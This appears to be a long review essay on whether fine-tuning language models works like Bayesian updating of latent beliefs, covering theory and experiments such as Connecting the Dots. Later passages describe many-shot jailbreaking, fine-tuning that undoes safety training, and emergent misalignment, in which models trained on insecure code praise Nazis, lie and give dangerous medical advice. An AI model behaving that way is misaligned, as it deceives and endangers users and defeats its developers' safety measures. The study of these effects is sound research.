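A learner that applied Bayes' rule again on each of k epochs, treating the same data as new evidence each time, would end up with a tempered posterior proportional to p(z) × p(D | z)^k. The learning rate also changes the power. A natural-gradient step with rate η on the expected loss adds η × log p(d | z) to each logit, so k epochs at that rate give a power of ηk. For example, if Paris has a prior of 0.25 and one distance favors it by 1.61 nats, its probability after three epochs is 0.35 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.98 at a rate of 1.

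For ordinary gradient descent this is only an analogy, because the factor π_z changes what each pass contributes. Under the analogy, more epochs or a higher learning rate should still push a model towards the hypothesis that fits best. But this doesn't explain why the models in Coins learned a probability of about 0.82 for a coin with a bias of 0.7. Four epochs would increase the evidence for 0.7 over 0.8 from 42 nats to 168, making a learner more certain of 0.7.

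Stopping gradient descent early keeps the model close to its starting weights. Suppose the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature c in some direction, and the learning rate is η. After t steps, gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηc)^t of the distance to the minimum in that direction. With ηc = 0.1, ten steps cover 65% of the distance, and with ηc = 0.001 they cover 1%. The weights therefore change quickly in directions where the data strongly affect the loss and stay near their starting values in the others, much as they would under a prior centred on those values. *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)* (2024) deliberately uses this effect in place of an explicit KL penalty, taking a single natural-gradient step from the prior.

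For linear models, early stopping is exactly equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) uses this equivalence to interpret a method for training networks that adapt quickly. For nonlinear models, early stopping only tends to keep the weights near their starting values. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) objects to treating this tendency as a real prior, because the starting weights need not encode the prior that researchers have in mind, and training for a fixed number of epochs doesn't balance the loss against distance from those weights.

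The second objection is serious for fine-tuning, where developers often fix the number of epochs in advance. The first has a further problem, because the implicit prior depends on distance between weights, while p(z) is the probability of a hypothesis. A pretrained model could assign Paris a higher probability than Ankara and still need a larger change in its weights to connect a code name to Paris than to Ankara.

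### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed fine-tuning in which the penalty is explicit. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a reply x, a reward function gives the reply a score R(x), and training raises the average score. If the objective includes nothing else, the optimal model always produces the highest-reward reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that even a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent it.

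The usual remedy is to subtract λ × KL(π ‖ π₀) from the average reward, where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π is the model during it. The best possible model is then

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. An invented case with three possible replies shows the effect of λ:

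| Reply | Original probability | Reward | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.035 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.963 | 1 |

Two replies with equal rewards would keep their original relative odds, which is how the penalty preserves the original model's variety.

The posterior here is over sequences of tokens, but the Bayesian account requires one over z. If the original model is a mixture over z, then π* is also a mixture, and the weight of each z changes from p(z) to p(z) × m_z / Z, where m_z is the average of exp(R(x)/λ) over the replies that component z produces. This change in weights is a Bayesian update of the latent variable. But the distribution of replies within each component also changes, from p(x | z) to p(x | z) × exp(R(x)/λ) / m_z. For example, a reward for politeness makes a polite persona more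 probable and also makes every persona more polite. The whole effect comes from the change in p(z) only if, within each component, all replies receive the same reward.

Locations and Coins used supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward function and usually no KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues describe its objective as minimising the divergence between the training data and the model. The original model doesn't appear in this objective, so any prior has to enter through the starting weights and the limited amount of training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result extends to implicit penalties of this kind. It adds that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain KL distance from the original.

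Even where the result applies, it describes the best possible model, not the path training takes to it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in earlier experiments with human feedback, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

### Posteriors over weights

A separate line of theory connects stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version that uses a random batch of examples at each step, to Bayesian inference over a network's weights w:

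p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(D | w)

Each w is a complete network, and each z is a possible fact that a single network can represent. Suppose the correct posterior for Paris is 0.625 and researchers fine-tune 1,000 copies of a model. If training draws each copy's weights from a posterior over w, 625 copies might be certain of Paris and 375 certain of London. If each copy instead has a posterior over z, all 1,000 give Paris a probability of 0.625. The average is 0.625 in both cases, so researchers have to compare individual copies to tell them apart.

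Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied what happens when SGD keeps a constant learning rate. It first approaches a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it, because each random batch gives a slightly different gradient. For a single weight, the variance of this bouncing is ηb²/(2Sc), where S is the batch size, c is the curvature of the loss and b² is the variance of the gradient from one example. The Bayesian posterior has a variance of 1/(Nc) for N training examples. The two are equal if

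η = 2S / (N × b²)

At that learning rate, the weight settings SGD visits are approximately samples from the posterior. With many weights, one learning rate generally can't match the posterior in every direction, but a suitable matrix of rates can do so exactly under the theory's assumptions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) makes a related argument that the amount of gradient noise acts as a temperature on the posterior.

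Mandt and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic around one minimum. Their tests included linear and logistic regression. They acknowledge that these assumptions often fail in the search phase, when SGD is still approaching the minimum, which is probably where much fine-tuning takes place. Locations used a single pass through the data, and Mandt and colleagues argue that SGD-based samplers produce at most about one independent sample per pass, even after they have settled. The loss in the theory also includes an explicit term for the prior on the weights, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

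In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) avoided assuming a single minimum by comparing functions instead of weights. They defined a function as the full set of labels that a network gives to a small test set. For each task they trained 10,000 to 1,000,000 networks from random starting weights, stopped each when it classified every training example correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They also estimated how often randomly drawn weights would give each function, counting only draws that fit the training data. Drawing enough weights to measure this directly is impractical, so they used Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

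The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network, on tasks that included handwritten digits and film reviews. They also agreed when Adam was used, with small differences that depended on the optimiser and its settings. Some functions were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others under the Bayesian estimate, and the more probable ones tended to be simple and accurate. Mingard and colleagues conclude that a network's preference for simple functions comes mainly from how many weight settings produce each function, and only secondarily from SGD.

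Neither result establishes a posterior over z. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues use a prior that comes from random weights rather than from pretraining, as in the Bayesian account. The agreement they found is also between frequencies across many networks, which do not measure the degree of belief inside one network.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of posterior by defining p(z | D) as the total posterior probability of all the weight settings that make a network behave as if z were true. The prior for Paris would then be the share of networks near the pretrained one that behave as if City 50337 were Paris. To test this, researchers would fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model with different batch orders. They would then compare the fraction of copies that give each answer to an independent estimate of those shares. A match would explain how often training leads to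 Paris, but it would not explain why a single copy might split its probability between Paris and London.

### Recent theory

Work from 2025 and 2026 has connected SGD more closely to Bayesian inference, mostly inference over weights. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions of weight space are hard to reach. They find that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior over weights, adjusted for how accessible each region is. This adjustment would matter for fine-tuning because a hypothesis could have high posterior probability and still be hard to reach from the pretrained weights.

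Their analysis draws on singular learning theory, which covers models where many weight settings compute the same function. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cautions that most results in that theory concern true Bayesian inference, and that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) works on this gap using idealised noisy dynamics, but networks with non-analytic activations, such as the widely used ReLU, would need a separate theory.

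A closer link to the toy model comes from attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens using softmax weights. Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive how training changes the score of each token. As Oursland restates their result, a gradient step changes the score of token j in proportion to

α_j × (u_j − ū)

where α_j is the token's current attention weight, u_j measures how much its information would lower the loss, and ū is the average of u over all tokens, weighted by attention. This has the same form as π_z × [p(d | z)/p(d) − 1]. A token that gets almost no attention also gets almost no gradient, however useful it would be. The slow start of the toy model therefore has a counterpart inside real transformers, although attention weights are not beliefs about a latent variable.

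The same research group found that small transformers can track exact posteriors over hidden task variables very precisely. The transformers do this inference while processing a prompt, so the group's account of training explains how gradient descent builds a network that can do Bayesian inference. It does not establish whether training is itself an inference about z. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* concerns the same kind of ability. The model fine-tuned on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian encoded quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers and partly used them in its recommendations. Exchanging these encoded beliefs between models transferred some of the advantage.

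*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) comes closest to describing a posterior that changes during training. It models a transformer as a weighted average of several predictors, with weights that depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. With only three fitted variables, this model predicts the transformer's outputs almost perfectly across a range of training conditions. However, its hypotheses are general strategies for a task rather than facts such as the identity of a city. The analysis also mainly covers sequences like those in training, while inductive out-of-context reasoning appears on questions unlike the training examples.

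### Measuring the prior before and after training

If fine-tuning does change p(z), the change should be measurable from outside. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, put increasing numbers of examples in a model's prompt and used the resulting curve to estimate its prior. With two tasks, their formula for the probability of the next correct answer after n examples is

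p(n) = [ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn)]

Here ρ₁ is the prior for the task the examples come from, and P₁ is the probability the model gives to a correct answer when it assigns that task probability 1. ρ₂ and P₂ are the same quantities for the alternative, and K is a fitted parameter that sets how much each example counts.

The formula distinguishes a change in the prior from a loss of knowledge. As n grows, p(n) approaches P₁ whatever the prior is, so lowering ρ₁ only delays the rise. If post-training cut a task's prior from 0.1 to 0.001, and each example favoured the task two to one, about seven more examples in the prompt would offset the cut. Destroying the model's knowledge of the task would lower P₁ itself, and no number of examples would restore it.

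Arora and colleagues first tried this on small transformers trained on the synthetic text from Xie et al., generated by five hidden Markov models in equal proportions. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, matching the training mixture. When they fitted the formula to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, its normalised error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three non-Bayesian formulas. It fitted whole curves no better than the others did.

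They then fine-tuned the transformers on text from only one of the five hidden Markov models. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the fitted priors but left the models' knowledge of each task largely intact. With more training, the fitted probabilities P for the other four tasks also fell, indicating that the models were losing knowledge of those tasks.

The prior moved abruptly once the amount of fine-tuning data passed a threshold, and the threshold was higher for larger networks. This fits poorly with the strongest version of the Bayesian claim, that training computes Bayes' rule exactly, because networks with similar priors and likelihoods should then need similar amounts of evidence whatever their size. The way gradient descent changes a large network must also affect how fast the prior moves.

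The training method also mattered. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts to favour one over the other. When the preferred texts came from one hidden Markov model and the rejected texts from the other four, DPO lowered the fitted P for all five tasks, including the preferred one. The formulas also fitted worse as training continued. A shift in p(z) alone therefore describes DPO's effect poorly, at least in these small models.

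Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour. But many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with harmful examples, still raised the fitted posterior for that behaviour to its maximum when there were enough examples. They interpret this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge, perhaps because tuning uses far less compute than pretraining.

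That reading agrees with other evidence that training often suppresses behaviour without erasing it. Poppi and Lukas (2026) describe in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* how later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training and bring back capabilities that developers had tried to remove. A lowered prior would allow this reversion, but the reversion doesn't show that the lowering followed Bayes' rule.

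The fitted priors also depend on the Bayesian formula, and another formula fits the data about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, against 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation. Arora and colleagues therefore say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Their prior is also over tasks and is updated by the prompt, so it is similar to the quantity that Bigelow and colleagues shifted with a steering vector. A matching experiment on Locations would fit the prior for "City 50337 is Paris" at several points during fine-tuning and compare each change with the log-likelihood of the distances the model had trained on by then.

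## How the prior from pretraining decides what is inferred

Arora and colleagues estimated a model's prior by fitting curves, but the curves don't show what in pretraining produced it. The Bayesian account's predictions depend on that source. If a city's prior comes from how often its name appears in text, the model should favor Istanbul over Ankara because people write more about Istanbul. If it comes from how the network stores cities, the model could still favor a rarely mentioned city.

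### What a network's prior could be

The most obvious candidate is how often a concept occurred in the pretraining text. Researchers can count this when developers publish the text, but they have to decide what to count. For the hypothesis that an unknown function adds 883, they could count "883", "add 883" or "x + 883", which have very different frequencies.

Another candidate is ease of expression. A network might already compute some quantity in a form that later layers can use, so that a small change in weights is enough to apply it to a new task. Researchers can test for this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read the quantity from the model's activations before fine-tuning, or by stating the hypothesis in a prompt. Ease of expression is hard to distinguish from a rival explanation that involves no prior, in which training favours the solution that needs the smallest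 change in weights.

The prior could also come from traits that occur together in text. If people who write in one dialect also tend to hold certain opinions, a model that learns to imitate the dialect may take on the opinions. To measure this, researchers can count how often the traits appear together, or prompt the original model with one trait and see how probable the other becomes. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a similar count of stances on eight policy issues in the training data of open models. The balance of stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of most base models, which have had only pretraining.

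Researchers can also measure the prior directly, whatever its source, by asking the original model the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

### Functions

The Functions task in *Connecting the Dots* covers hypotheses of varying complexity. Treutlein and colleagues gave each of 19 arithmetic functions a random six-letter name and fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short Python programs. About half of the programs print the output of one function for one whole number between −99 and 98. For example, if the function divides by 3 and rounds down, the model has to answer 6 for an input of 19. Each function appears with each input about 13 times.

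The other programs gave extra practice on eight of the functions. These programs applied one function to the output of another, added or subtracted two outputs, or added a whole number to an output. No program contained a definition of a function.

The fine-tuned models could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions but did poorly on the affine functions 3x + 2 and −5x + 3. Both were among the eight functions with extra practice, so too little training probably doesn't explain the poor results. The models could also find an input that produces a given output, although the training programs only went from input to output. Language models often fail to reverse what they learn, which is called the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models avoid it on the Functions task because the functions are simple and the models learned to invert functions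 in pretraining. In the mixture formula, that skill is part of the component p(y | x, z), not the prior.

Functions of similar complexity also gave very different results. The models wrote the correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often writing x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues think the models may have learned that the function adds a small constant without being able to specify which one. They also list tokenisation, the other functions in the training set and noise as possible causes.

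A low prior is a poor explanation for these failures because each example is strong evidence. Suppose the correct function starts at odds of one to a million against a rival, or −13.8 nats. If the printed output has a probability of 0.99 under the correct function and 0.0001 under the rival, each example adds log(9,900) = 9.2 nats, so two examples overturn the prior under Bayes' rule. Even gradient ascent in the toy model, which starts slowly on unlikely hypotheses, would need only about 60 examples at a learning rate of 1, far fewer than the roughly 2,500 single calls each function had in the experiment.

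### Functions with large constants

Treutlein and colleagues considered whether the models succeeded only because pretraining text contains many examples of such simple functions. They repeated the experiment with 20 functions that add or subtract a constant of up to 1,000. The models could still write definitions and compute inverses, including for x + 883.

This is only weak evidence against a prior based on frequency, even though such definitions are probably rare in text. With thousands of nearly decisive examples, a model should learn x + 883 even if the function's prior probability is one in a million. For the same reason, a low prior is a poor explanation of the earlier failures. The function was also among the 14 with extra practice. Because every function in this set was an addition or subtraction, the model only had to find the constant.

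The result is evidence against the idea that rarity alone makes a function hard to state. "Add 5" is surely more common in text than "add 883", yet the models defined x + 883 but failed to define x + 5. The comparison is imperfect because the two functions came from separate experiments with different sets of functions.

Varying the number of examples would test frequency better. Under Bayes' rule, with the likelihoods above, a constant whose prior is 1,000 times lower would need less than one extra example. If learning has a slow start like the toy model's, the difference could be much larger. If common and rare constants took equally long to learn, frequency would be a poor measure of the prior.

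### Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning

In Functions, the model can infer from the names that there is something to learn about each one, but Mixture of Functions has no names. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers chose two functions from x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x mod 2 (the remainder after division by 2) and x/2 rounded down. Each of the 6,000 training documents contains a general instruction and three input-output pairs from one of the two functions. The latent variable is the set of two functions, and no instruction mentions that such a set exists.

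The models learned the training task almost perfectly. When Treutlein and colleagues listed all five functions and asked which could have produced the outputs, the models did poorly, but better than the baseline. They also did better than the baseline when asked how many functions there were. So a model can represent a latent variable that has no name, at least well enough to affect its answers.

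The prior is unlikely to explain the low scores. There are only ten possible pairs, so a uniform prior would give each a probability of 1/10, which is 2.2 nats below even odds. The failure seems to occur between predicting the outputs and answering questions about where they came from. A model could learn to produce outputs from either function without inferring anything about the pair.

Parity Learning comes closest to removing the prior's influence. It uses eight variables with random five-letter names, four set to 1 and four to 0. In each training example, the model must say whether the sum of four, five or six of these variables is odd or even. Since the names are random and the values are balanced, pretraining gives the model little reason to favour either value for a particular variable.

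The examples are informative mainly in combination. If all we know is that X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 is odd, X1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a variable can appear more than once in a sum, so some sums reduce to one variable. For instance, X1 + X1 + X2 + X3 + X3 is odd exactly when X2 is 1. Counting the combinations shows that about 18% of five-variable sums reduce in this way, or roughly 6% of the training set if the three lengths are equally common.

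After fine-tuning on 32,000 of these examples, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct values. Eight suitably chosen examples would determine every variable, so an exact Bayesian reasoner would be certain. Neither a low prior nor an inability to represent a 0 or a 1 can explain the missing 20%. The problem must be in how training combines the evidence or in how the model turns the result into an answer.

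### Larger models

Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4 on every task except Functions, which would have cost too much. GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5 on questions about the latent variables in all four tasks. For Coins, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, it did no better than GPT-3.5 on held-out examples of the training task, so its advantage was not simply a closer fit to the data.

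On the Bayesian account, GPT-4 could have a better prior, or it could be better at using a latent variable once it has inferred one. Stating the variable in the prompt would help separate these possibilities. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of size alone, because OpenAI has not disclosed how the models' architectures and fine-tuning methods differ.

A larger model is not always better at reporting what it has inferred. In the Parity Learning task, the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was better than the one with 70 billion at stating the variables' values, although the larger model was better at using them in code that formats text or chooses between two branches.

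Some evidence suggests that larger models have more useful priors for ordinary fine-tuning. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compares the usual loss, −log p, with −p, where p is the probability of the correct token. The gradient of −p is p times the gradient of −log p, so a model trained on −p learns little from tokens it gives low probability and relies more on its prior. In tests of general instruction-following, judges preferred the −p version about 41–42% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter model and 57–58% for a 14-billion-parameter model. None of these tests involved inferring a latent variable.

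### Sports teams and political beliefs

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry expected a model trained to like sports teams from the American South to become more conservative, and one trained to like teams from coastal states to become more liberal, because these traits occur together in text. The latent variable would be the kind of person answering, including their home region and the politics associated with it.

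Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weights model from Alibaba, separately on each dataset for four epochs. The Southern dataset had 99 examples and the coastal one had 98. Every example paired a question about the model's favourite sports team with the name of a professional or college team. Terry then asked the original model and both fine-tuned models nine pre-registered questions, such as how much they supported gay marriage or the Republican Party on a scale from 0 to 9, and compared the probabilities of the answers.

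The prediction failed. Both fine-tuned models' answers shifted from those of the original model, but mostly in the same way, and neither model had a clear political leaning. Both gave higher ratings of support for the right to own guns and for abortion. The original put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned models spread theirs more widely. Both occasionally rated support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always rated it at 9.

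This result counts against the specific prediction more than against the Bayesian account. Terry assumed that the original model linked teams to politics but did not measure the link. Even if the fine-tuned models were certain of the region, their political answers could differ only as much as the original model's answers differ between Southern and coastal fans. For example, if the original model gave a 55% chance that one group supports a party and 45% for the other, the fine-tuned models would differ by at most 10 percentage points. With only one model per dataset, random variation between training runs could hide such a difference. Some Southern states, such as Florida, are also coastal, and the paper doesn't explain which dataset their teams went into.

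Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions. The original model usually denies having opinions, and every training example contradicts that denial. This would explain why the two models changed in similar ways. Terry also suggests that fine-tuning made the models less coherent. When asked to explain unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense.

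A third model, trained on neutral data of the same form, would help to separate these explanations, because fine-tuning can change a model's preferences even when the data express none. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probability of naming particular animals shifted during fine-tuning on data generated without any preference. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) finds that both fine-tuning and prompt wording significantly affect political test scores.

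### The circularity objection

A defender of the Bayesian account can explain the sports result by saying that "a person with opinions" had a higher prior than "a Southerner". They can explain the Ankara result the same way, by saying that Istanbul must have had the higher prior, and likewise the x + 5 result. If researchers work out the prior from what the model learned, they can explain any outcome this way, so the account makes no predictions.

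An independent measure of the prior has to come from the pretraining text, from the model before fine-tuning, or from a deliberate change to pretraining. It also has to support a prediction that could fail, such as the prediction from Bayes' rule that a hypothesis with a higher prior should need less evidence to reach the same posterior probability.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* by varying the amount of pretraining data. They trained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned the models to sort sentences into two classes, using data that fit two rules equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether "the" comes before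 "a". To find out which rule each model had learned, they tested it on sentences that the two rules would classify differently.

Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rules from unambiguous data, but they used the superficial ones when both fit. Only the public version used the grammatical rules with some regularity. When Warstadt and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training data with examples that only the grammatical rule fit, models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to that rule. Bayes' rule predicts this, because a hypothesis with a higher prior needs less evidence. The results for models with little pretraining also show that a model can be able to represent a hypothesis without giving it a high prior.

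*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested how the ease of extracting a feature affects the evidence a model needs to learn it. The measure of ease was description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations. Features that a classifier learns quickly have short descriptions. In a synthetic task for a small network, the correct rule competed with a misleading feature that usually appeared alongside it. When the two were about equally easy to extract, the network learned the rule with only 0.1% of the examples showing the misleading feature alone. When the rule was about 1,000 times harder to extract, the network failed even with a large share of such examples. Tests on pretrained language models, including BERT and GPT-2, supported the same relationship.

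This answers the charge of circularity because the measure comes from a separate task. But Lovering and colleagues computed it by training all of a classifier's weights, so they used how easily a feature is learned in one task to predict whether a model would learn it in another. That prediction can hold even if the model has no beliefs.

### Frequency against ease of expression

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) came closer to inductive out-of-context reasoning. Mehri and Schütze took a relation the model already knew, such as the continent of each place, and replaced its answers with random animal names. In a fictional setting, every European place might have a crab as its emblem and every Asian place a zebra. They fine-tuned the model on some of the places and tested it on others, such as Munich. To answer "crab" for Munich, the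 model had to use the continent, which no training example mentioned.

Models generally performed better on the held-out items of relations for which a linear probe could more accurately read the original answer from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original relation, the number of answers and training items, and how often the items appeared in a large open corpus. Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 that fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy.

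This supports ease of expression over frequency, although the corpus only approximated each model's pretraining data. The counts also measured how often names such as Munich appear, not how often text connects Munich to Europe. Mehri and Schütze trained every model until it had learned all its training items, so they did not test whether relations that are easier to decode with a linear probe need fewer examples. The direction account would predict the same correlation, because a few added directions can use a relation that a linear probe can decode.

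Sampling the model before fine-tuning gives a measure closer to a probability. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for the code numbers of 800 medical terms, 50 times each, before training it on the answers. Terms with at least one correct sample took 2.9 epochs to learn on average, and the rest took 11.4. Terms with at least 10% correct samples took 1.0. The frequency of a term's code number and the term's number of entries in a disease database also made a significant difference, but how often the term appeared in medical papers did not. The training data stated these facts outright, so the study measures how the prior affects memorising rather than inferring a latent variable.

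Predicting the size of an effect is harder than predicting its direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for forecasting unintended behaviour from a dataset before training. In one test on Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted a rate of 23.2% for a behaviour that reached 63.4% after fine-tuning. It got the direction right, while simpler methods based on keywords or meaning predicted no change.

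### When a low probability spreads further

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov et al., 2025) seems to point the other way. The researchers trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing one of 12 keywords. After learning a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. This spread was common when the keyword's probability in the text before training was below about one in a thousand, and rare when it was higher.

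The apparent conflict arises because the prior is the probability of a hypothesis, while Sun and colleagues measured the probability of the data. Under Bayes' rule, an example that the model found unlikely can change its beliefs more. But the usual loss also has a larger gradient for improbable tokens, so every account of fine-tuning predicts a stronger effect from surprising text. It is also hard to name a sensible latent variable that would explain why a model describes both joy and sand as vermilion.

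### Where the update happens

If models from different developers learned similar associations from similar text, a trait should spread in similar ways across them. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured how often the same trait appeared in other domains. When the rates were plotted on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the results for each pair of domains fell close to a single line shared by all the models. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth model's results well for flattery (median R² of 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

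These lines let researchers predict a new model's behaviour without looking at its answers outside the training domain. They don't measure the new model's prior, because they come from other fine-tuned models and the prediction also requires the new model's rate inside the training domain.

The slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained. For OLMo 3 7B, trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on extreme sports, it was 1.15 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.69 when they updated only the last three. A single prior for the whole model can't account for this difference, just as it can't account for the effect of where the LoRA matrices were placed in the Gemma runs. A usable measure of ease of expression would therefore have to specify which weights training can change.

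## What training examples count as evidence for

In Locations and Coins, the likelihood p(d | z) follows from geometry or from the bias of a coin. When the latent variable is the kind of author a model imitates, the likelihood is vaguer, because it depends on how likely each kind of author is to write a given reply to a given prompt. The same reply can therefore be evidence for different kinds of author if the prompt changes.

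### Explaining away

Suppose a training example answers a coding task with insecure code and no warning to the user. The author could be malicious, or helpful but occasionally careless. The table uses a prior probability of 0.01 that the author is malicious, and likelihoods invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Likelihood of the insecure code if malicious | Likelihood if helpful | Added to the log-odds for malicious | Probability of a malicious author afterwards |
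|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary coding task | 0.60 | 0.02 | +3.40 | 0.23 |
| A request for insecure code to show a class | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.011 |

Without the request, one example raises the probability of a malicious author from 1% to 23%, and a second raises it to 90%. With the request, the probability hardly changes, because a helpful author would write the same code. This is called explaining away. When an effect has two possible causes, knowing that one is present weakens the evidence for the other.

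Very weak evidence can still add up over a whole fine-tuning set. At 0.05 nats each, about 85 requested examples would make the malicious and helpful authors equally likely, and 6,000 would make an exact Bayesian reasoner almost certain of malice. For 6,000 examples to no more than double the odds of malice, the likelihoods under the two authors would have to be within about 0.01% of each other. If a malicious author would sometimes ignore the request and do something worse, insecure code on request would instead be slight evidence for the helpful author. So the account predicts less misalignment when the prompt contains a request, but it can't predict how much less without measured likelihoods.

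### Emergent misalignment and the teaching control

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In these examples, the assistant answers coding requests with insecure code that the user didn't ask for, and never mentions that it is insecure. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results.

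In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on a dataset in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. The assistant also wrote insecure code in the original dataset, which did produce misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the difference. On the Bayesian account, the educational request gives the assistant a benign reason to write insecure code, which makes the code weaker evidence of malicious intent.

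Later tests complicate this reading. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. They then added to the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, a sentence about teaching a cybersecurity class. The models now gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the model without fine-tuning gave none. Dubiński and colleagues also found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when they added cues from the educational training prompts to the test questions.

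Explaining away predicts the opposite. If a teaching request makes insecure code innocent, the model should have the least reason to infer malice in a teaching context, yet that is where the misalignment appeared. The models may have learned a narrower hypothesis, that the assistant is malicious only when someone mentions teaching. This would predict the training data just as well without affecting answers to ordinary test questions. Misaligned answers were rare in the test by Tan and colleagues, so the request could still have explained away much of the evidence of malice.

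Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, and they also produced it without any request. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The rates changed when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string:

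| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

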